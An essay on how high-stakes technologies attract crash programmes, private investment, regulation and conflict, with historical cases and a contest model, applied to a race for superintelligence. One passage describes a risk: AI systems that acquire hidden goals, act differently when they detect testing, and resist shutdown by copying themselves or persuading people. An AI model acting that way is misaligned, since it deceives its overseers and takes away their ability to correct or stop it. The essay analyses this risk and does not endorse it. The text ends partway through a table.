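# How High-Stakes Technologies Lead to Large Investment, Regulation and Conflict, and What This Implies for Superintelligence

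## What makes a technology high-stakes, and why superintelligence counts as one

A technology is high-stakes if decision-makers believe it could greatly affect wealth, military power or human survival. Nuclear fission was high-stakes by the early 1940s, recombinant DNA was by the mid-1970s, and artificial intelligence is now. The decision-makers are the people who can move money, write rules or command forces. They include heads of government, generals, company boards, investors and, early on, the scientists who first see what the technology might do.

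The definition depends on what people believe about a technology because they have to act before its effects arrive. A minister deciding whether to fund a new weapon has only estimates to go on, and will spend the same money whether or not they turn out to be right. Physicists in the United States pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. German physicists never came close, but the US government did not learn that until late in the war. People can also be slow to recognize a real danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction. They argue that this may make states less likely to go to war over it, but also less likely to guard against the AI itself.

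People who believe a technology is high-stakes tend to respond in three ways. They invest in it to own it or profit from it, restrict it through rules, pauses and treaties or by keeping it from others, or fight over it. The atomic bomb drew all three responses. The United States paid for the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, commits all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons. In 1981 Israel destroyed a reactor near Baghdad from the air because its government believed Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons.

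### AGI, superintelligence and the value of being first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is stricter. It requires a commercial system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Two forecasters who expect the same AI progress can therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart.

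Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice.

A first-mover advantage is the extra benefit of getting a technology first. It is often temporary. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and even then it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, is much rarer. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it any longer.

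In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strategic question its current form by asking whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether its makers would control what they had built. His answer to the first part depended largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent. If this takes decades, rivals have time to catch up, but if it takes weeks or months, the leader may finish before anyone else has properly started.

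### The intelligence explosion argument

The argument for a fast transition to superintelligence predates Bostrom's book. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. The modern version of this "intelligence explosion" starts at a lower level of capability, with AI that can do the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. A developer can run many copies of these systems, which speeds up research. Faster research yields better systems, which then do more of the research.

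According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year in early 2025, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Improvements after the main training run added roughly another factor of three. The combined effect was equivalent to training runs growing more than 30-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. As long as AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort grows at a rate closer to AI's, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress would then likely happen in less than a decade.

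Much of the disagreement is over whether the process feeds on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Let *a* be the number of doublings of research labour that come from one doubling of the AI's efficiency, *b* the doublings of research effort that come from one doubling of labour, and *c* the doublings of efficiency that come from one doubling of all the effort spent so far. With the stock of chips held fixed, progress accelerates if *a* × *b* × *c* is greater than one and slows down if it is less. As an invented example, suppose *a* = 1 and *c* = 1.5. If research needs only labour, *b* is 1, the product is 1.5, and progress accelerates. If experiments also need scarce chips, *b* might be 0.5, which makes the product 0.75,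 and progress slows down.

Finally, faster research could turn a small lead in AI into a large one, though even a large lead would not necessarily give the leader decisive power. Suppose that two developers are six months apart, and that the leader has automated its research and now works ten times as fast as before. By the time the second developer reaches the same point, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. But some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent.

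### Physical and organisational limits

The main objection is that progress requires more than thinking. A drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. Sceptics also point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. They expect progress to speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and much less in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics. Institutions also cause delays. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results.

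This doubt is weaker than it first seems. It applies to how soon superintelligence would change factories and hospitals, but less to AI research, which is mostly software and whose main physical input is chips. Slow institutions also do not make a fast technology safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

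*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 study, reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They disagreed about whether automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### How widespread the belief is

Expert forecasts have moved earlier, though not evenly. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that optimists about the field may be more inclined to answer such surveys and that the wording of a question can change the result a great deal. For example, when the 2023 respondents were asked about the full automation of all occupations, the date for even odds was 2116.

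The Forecasting Research Institute put its stricter definition of AGI to a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or sooner. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effects would rank with those of electricity by 2040, a 24% chance that they would rank with those of agriculture, and an 11% chance that they would rank with those of the rise of humans. Progress may already be outpacing these forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

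One question in the 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to the same survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction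 warning*).

The main source of evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

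The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

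Forecasters drew very different conclusions from the report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave it as their biggest single reason to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Davidson changed his view less. He argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless, but that a shortage of chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

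Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, as a sensible company would if AI made them more productive. He also points to a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest models. By his calculation, that implies AI makes research labour only about 1.3 times as fast. But the survey question compared the newest models with an older one rather than with no AI, so 1.3 probably understates the whole effect. His other objection, that automated AI research might stall short of superintelligence for lack of data from other fields, is harder to answer, because METR measured only progress towards automating AI research.

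The speed-up looks fairly well supported, at least on benchmarks. How much AI contributed to it is much less certain, and the explosion argument depends on that contribution. Decision-makers are already acting despite this uncertainty. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". It is less clear what Chinese leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

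### A danger to the winner as well as the loser

Most earlier contests over a technology mainly threatened the side that came second. The first state to build an atomic bomb had to fear accidents and, in time, retaliation, but not that the bomb would choose its own target. Germ weapons are a partial precedent, since they can infect the army that releases them, but superintelligence would make the problem of control much worse. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race to build it. A rival may get there first or the race may set off a war, as in past arms races, and the winner may also build a system that it cannot control.

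Developers train AI by rewarding it for behaving as they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so good conduct in training does not show which goal the system has acquired. Tests are of limited help because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with no one able to switch the system off. A system far more capable than its developers might therefore resist correction, even without any ill will towards them, by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people not to shut it down.

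None of this is certain. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that Good himself made his 1965 claim for the ultraintelligent machine conditional on the machine staying sufficiently controllable.

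If the danger of losing control of a superintelligence is real, winning the race to build one is worth less, because the winner is still exposed to that danger. Staying out of the race does not protect a state either, since a system that escapes a rival's control threatens everyone. But the danger changes behaviour only where people believe in it, and a government that believes in the benefits of winning but not in the danger will race much as it would for any other weapon. Belief in the danger is now common among AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

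## How governments come to fund crash programmes

A crash programme is a state project that spends heavily and pursues several routes at once to save time. In the best-documented cases, someone gave officials a credible reason to think that the technology would work, and the officials feared that a rival would get it before them. A sponsor with enough authority then committed the money, and the managers spread it over several approaches because they could not tell which would succeed. The Manhattan Project went through all of these steps, but about three years passed between the first warning and a firm decision to build a bomb.

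### From the Einstein letter to the Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was interested. Einstein acknowledged in the letter that such a bomb might be too heavy to carry by air. In October Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, which Martinez and Byrne describe as the US government's first official step in atomic research. The committee gave the physicists $6,000 for materials. Officials now had reason to fear Germany, but nobody could tell them how much uranium a bomb would need.

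In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, changed that estimate. They calculated that about a kilogram of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, might be enough for a bomb, and that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. Their estimate of the quantity needed was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But an aircraft could carry even that much, and a large enough factory could produce it. Frisch and Peierls also argued that the only real defence against such a bomb was the threat to answer with another, so Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack with one.

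A British committee code-named MAUD spent fifteen months studying whether an atomic bomb was feasible. In July 1941 it reported that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant to produce it would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. These estimates gave officials something specific to act on. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt that October. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein credits the British calculations with getting the American work moving after two unproductive years.

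Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Roosevelt tentatively approved building an atomic bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December, by which time the Army was running the project under General Leslie Groves.

In May 1942, Bush's advisers had five candidate methods for making bomb material. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, by centrifuge, by forcing a gas through porous barriers, or with electromagnets. The other two used different kinds of reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. James Conant, Bush's deputy, warned that if they dropped any of the five, they might unknowingly drop the fastest. The managers gave up on the centrifuge later that year, but they built full-scale plants for the other two separation methods and huge plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. In 1944 they added a plant for another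 separation method.

The Manhattan Project benefited from pursuing several methods at once. None of the uranium separation plants worked well enough alone, so by 1945 engineers were passing uranium through them in sequence. In 1944 the designers at Los Alamos found that plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They had to invent a much more difficult design, with the uranium bomb as a backup in case it failed.

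Duplication was also expensive. Bush once guessed that the expanded project would cost $400 million, but it cost about five times as much. According to Wellerstein, the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80% of the money and Los Alamos only 4%. Few people could object to the spending. Bush had told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the secrecy, so the early funds came from money the president could spend at his discretion. By 1944 a few leaders in Congress were approving further requests while knowing almost nothing about the work. The bomb's purpose also changed, since scientists had asked for it to deter Germany and the United States used it against Japan.

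### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compares the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme. The table gives her cost figures and common estimates of the workforce.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
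| Cost in the money of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Workforce at its peak | about 130,000 (nearly 1 in 1,000 Americans) | about 400,000 (roughly 1 in 500) |

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the same peak for the Manhattan Project but 0.8% of GDP for the space effort, mainly because it counts all of NASA, the US space agency, while Stine counts only Apollo. In Stine's figures for the peak year of 1966, Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion, which would put the whole agency at about 0.6% of GDP. The rest of the gap seems to come from accounting. Federal budget tables show that NASA spent about $5.9 billion that year, close to 0.8%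 of GDP, and Stine's $4.5 billion probably covers only the agency's research and development account. For comparing AI with Apollo itself, 0.4% is therefore the right figure.

The choice of price index matters even more for the total. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* puts the cost of Apollo up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Stine's figure of $98 billion would rise to only about $150 billion with general inflation, even though it includes the later landings. The Planetary Society probably counts more supporting projects as part of Apollo and uses an index for aerospace costs, which have risen faster than other prices.

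### Demonstration as a trigger

The Manhattan Project began with calculations suggesting that an atomic bomb was possible. Governments fund a crash programme faster when a rival successfully demonstrates a technology, because the demonstration proves that it is possible and shows who already has it.

Soviet spies had sent Moscow the substance of the MAUD report by the autumn of 1941, and the Soviet Union started a small bomb project during the war. But its leaders were fighting for survival and suspected that some of the intelligence was a trick. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a special committee with almost unlimited access to labour and materials. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining and construction. Beria's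 scientists worked on plutonium and on several ways to separate uranium, as the Americans had. But for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949, they copied the American plutonium design that Soviet spies had obtained, because they knew it worked.

The American response to Sputnik was slower. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Congress created NASA the following year, but President Eisenhower saw no reason to race to the Moon. His successor, John F. Kennedy, asked for a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space. Kennedy had told his advisers to find a contest in space that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun suggested the Moon because a landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything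 the Soviets had, so the Soviet lead would matter little. NASA's spending rose from about $0.4 billion in 1960 to $5.9 billion in 1966.

Apollo relied less than the Manhattan Project on pursuing several methods at once. NASA's engineers argued for about a year over how to get to the Moon, chose one method in 1962 and built hardware only for that one. They knew enough about rockets to choose without building the alternatives first.

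### When the money stops, and when it fails

NASA's spending peaked three years before the first Moon landing. By then its contractors had built the launch sites and done most of the expensive development work. Congress was also paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and the Soviet Union looked less likely to get to the Moon first. After the 1969 landing won the race, NASA cancelled the last three planned missions. Its share of federal spending fell from 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975.

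The Strategic Defense Initiative failed in a different way. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme had a feared rival, the president as its sponsor, and many technical routes to try, including interceptor rockets, particle beams, and lasers on the ground and in space. Its backers could not show that any of these would stop a large attack. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society found that the beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether they could work. The Soviet Union could also have responded with more warheads and decoys, which would probably have cost less than the defences needed to stop them.

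The United States spent about $30 billion, unadjusted for inflation, on the Strategic Defense Initiative before the Clinton administration replaced it in 1993 with a programme aimed mainly at shorter-range missiles. The initiative never produced the missile shield that Reagan had asked for. Supporters say it pushed Soviet leaders to negotiate, but historians dispute this. The European Union's Human Brain Project also missed its goal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Government Capacity* describes how the project spent €1 billion over ten years without simulating a whole human brain. Scientists had objected from the start that the necessary technology did not exist.

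Superintelligence resembles the bomb in that developers have good evidence about how to make progress: more computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI. A government that funded this work would probably get more capable AI. But nobody has comparable evidence that people could control a superintelligence, so a programme to build a controllable one would start, on control, about where the missile shield started in 1983.

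### Proposals for an AI crash programme

The United States has not, so far, started an AI crash programme, but a government commission has proposed one. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put an AGI project first among its recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this proposal, Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

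The commissioners defined AGI as AI that at least equals humans in all cognitive domains and would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is much closer to superintelligence. They asked Congress to pay for the project but, as Martina and Tong (2024) pointed out in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, offered no specific investment strategy. A year later, none of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly repeated the idea, although one of them, on advanced technology, is classified. Another proposed a national effort in quantum computing, which the commissioners justified by presuming that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and hiding its best work. Fear of a rival can therefore lead officials to propose such programmes before anyone has shown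 that the rival is racing.

The nearest thing to a federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists twelve grants totalling $159 million, for work such as simulating a fusion device, mapping RNA structures and designing enzymes. The department promotes them as "Super Intelligence" for science, but they fund the use of AI on research problems, not attempts to build superintelligence.

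The Genesis Mission's funding is also modest. After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of what the US would spend today at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November 2026 would cap the department's Genesis work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting its impact.

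Stine's comparison helps explain why Congress has held back. She also looked at federal spending on energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, which never rose above about 0.1% of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, a threatening rival and a single customer, the government. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell on the open market. The Genesis Mission looks much more like energy research. No single event, like a test explosion or a Moon landing, would prove that it had succeeded.

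Chinese state support is larger but harder to add up, because it passes through national funds, local governments and state banks as well as the central budget. In May 2024 Beijing set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry, and in January 2025 an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The USCC lists AI among the industries that receive massive subsidies from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that China is deliberately spreading AI models that anyone can download to make other countries dependent on them, a strategy "backed by state policy and capital". The committee wants the United States to build its own alternative, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but its claim fits what Chinese officials have announced. A government plan from August 2025 set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI, including 70%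 for devices and agents by 2027. The public record shows China funding chips, companies and adoption rather than a single crash project to build AGI, though it could be running one in secret.

### How much computing a national project could buy

Berg and Ho asked what would happen if the United States launched such a project. They imagined the government starting it, pooling private companies' computing power, and spending as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at their peaks. In 2025, the Manhattan Project's share would have been about $122 billion a year, and NASA's about $244 billion.

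Their first method assumes that the project spends the larger sum every year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. At the prices they used, a dollar bought enough Nvidia H100 capacity for about 22 billion calculations per second, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. Over three years, the project would buy chips capable of about 1.7 × 10²² calculations per second. They then assumed a 100-day training run, with the chips working at 40% of their rated speed and using a less precise number format that doubles their output, which gives a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would give half as many.

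The second method uses projected sales of Nvidia chips to American customers, without considering the budget. If the government pooled nearly all of those chips, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Berg and Ho's final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about two years ahead of the trend at the time.

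Electricity would be a challenge, but probably not the main one. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

There are good reasons to treat the estimate as an upper limit. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, might prompt the United States to launch a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Developers normally work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones, and extra money could not easily shorten that process. A project on this scale would also push up the price of chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge these three problems. Companies also use many of their chips to serve paying customers, so pooling nearly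 all of them for 100 days would shut down much of that business. Finally, the estimate covers only computing power and does not show how much more capable the resulting AI would be.

### What a state project would add

In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the US government paid for technology that no company would have built. With AI, the largest American technology companies already spend more on data centres each year, as a share of GDP, than either programme cost in its peak year. A government would therefore help AI development less by adding money than by contributing other things.

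Pooling the country's AI computing under one organisation would do more. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring progress in scale forward by about a year, even without other help. But pooling would also remove part of what made the Manhattan Project work, which was pursuing several approaches at once. AI companies now pursue different approaches, so if one fails, work on the others continues. A government that put all the chips into one training run would depend on a single approach.

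A state could also pay for work that companies neglect. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) calls for public funding of safety research, protection against theft, new energy supplies, and technical approaches other than the ones companies favour. Chessen and Martell argue that Apollo is a better model than the Manhattan Project because it was public and civilian and its technology had many uses. They think a secret military project would concentrate power, lose public trust and provoke an arms race with China, which might well win a contest to build power stations and data centres. They also expect AGI to be useful across the whole economy, so the country that applies it best would gain more than the one that invents it first.

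The case against secrecy is strong. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress, and an AI project would have to guard software that a thief can copy. The argument about wide use is more doubtful for superintelligence, since a very fast transition could let one developer pull far ahead before others had time to apply the technology. Chessen and Martell's programme also lacks what most helped Apollo, the single goal and deadline that Kennedy set. It has seven objectives, from education and health care to diplomacy, and spreading the work that widely could make it end up like the energy research of the 1970s.

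A state project would also change who makes the decisions. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray, but she accepts that it is useful to compare company heads, who now decide almost alone whether to release models that could harm millions of people, with a US president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. A government in charge of AI development could slow it down, which no single company can do while its competitors continue. But the government might choose not to. The Manhattan Project's leaders had an obvious moment to reconsider when Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, later recalled that his laboratory never worked harder to speed up the project than in the weeks that followed.

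## How expected profit draws in private capital

Private companies pay for most AI development. If companies expect one winner to take most of the profit from a technology, each has reason to spend far more than it would in an ordinary market. The economists Naudé, Gries and Dimitri call this winner-takes-all effect a strong motive for large firms to invest in AGI. The effect can lead competitors to spend, in total, most of what winning is worth.

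### A contest for a single prize

Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out the standard model. Suppose *n* equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*. One firm wins the whole prize, no firm recovers what it spends, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends *x* and all firms together spend *X*, its expected profit is *V* × *x*/*X* − *x*.

An extra dollar raises the firm's expected winnings by *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*², and the firm keeps adding money until this equals one dollar. The *n* firms are equal and spend equal amounts, so *X* = *nx*. Each firm therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

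If five firms compete for a $1 trillion prize, each spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each firm's 20% chance of winning is worth $200 billion on average, so it expects a profit of $40 billion, even though four of the five will lose the $160 billion they spent.

If all five firms halved their spending to $80 billion, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and its expected profit would triple to $120 billion. But if four of them stayed at that level, the fifth could raise its spending to about $246 billion, which would give it a 43% chance of winning and an expected profit of about $189 billion. Every firm has this incentive and knows that the others do too.

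Spending also depends on how much each firm believes the prize is worth. Suppose only two firms compete and both value the prize at $500 billion. By Corchón's formulas, each spends $125 billion. If one firm raises its estimate to $1 trillion, it spends $222 billion and the other spends $111 billion, which raises total spending by a third.

### What the model leaves out

AI companies sell products during the race, so a company that loses still earns revenue. This can lead companies to spend more on the race. Suppose every firm recovers half its spending from ordinary sales, whether it wins or not. Each dollar invested then costs a firm 50 cents on net, and the five firms spend $1.6 trillion instead of $800 billion.

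Firms also spend less if spending has less effect on who wins. If a firm that spends four times as much as a rival is only twice as likely to win, the five firms' total spending falls to $400 billion.

The prize may also grow as firms do more research. *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* (Chung, 1996) shows that firms generally still spend too much, unless their chances of winning depend only weakly on spending. In one example, the prize is twice the square root of total spending. Two firms would earn the most combined profit by spending one unit in total, but when they compete they spend 2.25 units and lose a quarter of that profit.

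Chung's calculation does not include the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Spending that is excessive for the companies could therefore still be good for everyone else, provided the technology does no great harm.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), applies a contest model to AI companies' accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if lower prices would not attract many more customers. Nobody can observe the efficient level directly, so these estimates depend on how accurate the model is.

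### The railway and telecoms booms

Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reports that Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul sees many features of earlier manias in the AI boom. One of those manias was the British railway mania of the 1840s. The first main lines had paid good dividends, so promoters rushed to plan more. In 1846 Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new routes, several times the length of the existing network. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at close to 7% of GDP.

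Investors could buy railway shares with a small deposit, but they had to pay the rest whenever the company asked for it. Many had promised more than they could pay. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and most of the losses fell on ordinary shareholders. Companies never built about a third of the approved mileage. Even so, the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and trains still run on many of those lines.

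The American telecoms boom was smaller, with investment peaking at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000. Companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, partly because of a bad forecast. WorldCom, one of the largest, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing roughly twelvefold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. Engineers also found ways to send many more signals through each fibre, so existing cables could carry much of the growth.

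In 2002 analysts estimated that companies were using less than 3% of the fibre in the ground. WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, and telecoms shares lost about $2 trillion. Lenders also lost heavily. Global Crossing, which had listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt, sold a controlling stake for $250 million. But the cables remained, and the cheap capacity later helped video streaming and cloud computing grow.

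An AI bust would leave less behind than a fibre bust, because fibre can last for decades while AI chips lose most of their value within several years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a data-centre campus that draws 200 megawatts at about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

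### The AI build-out in 2025 and 2026

Published totals for AI investment differ mainly because they cover different companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes this as nearly three times what the four spent two years earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh also includes Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) covers the five largest American technology firms, while the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), leaves out Microsoft but includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

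These companies are all American, but their totals include what they build abroad and things like Amazon's warehouses, which have little to do with AI. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) instead measures spending inside the United States on data centres and their equipment, regardless of who owns them.

| Source | What the total covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | – | $720–740 billion |
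| Van Nieuwerburgh | The same four and Oracle | over $400 billion | over $800 billion |
| Wachter and Wachter | Five largest US technology firms | $380 billion | about double |
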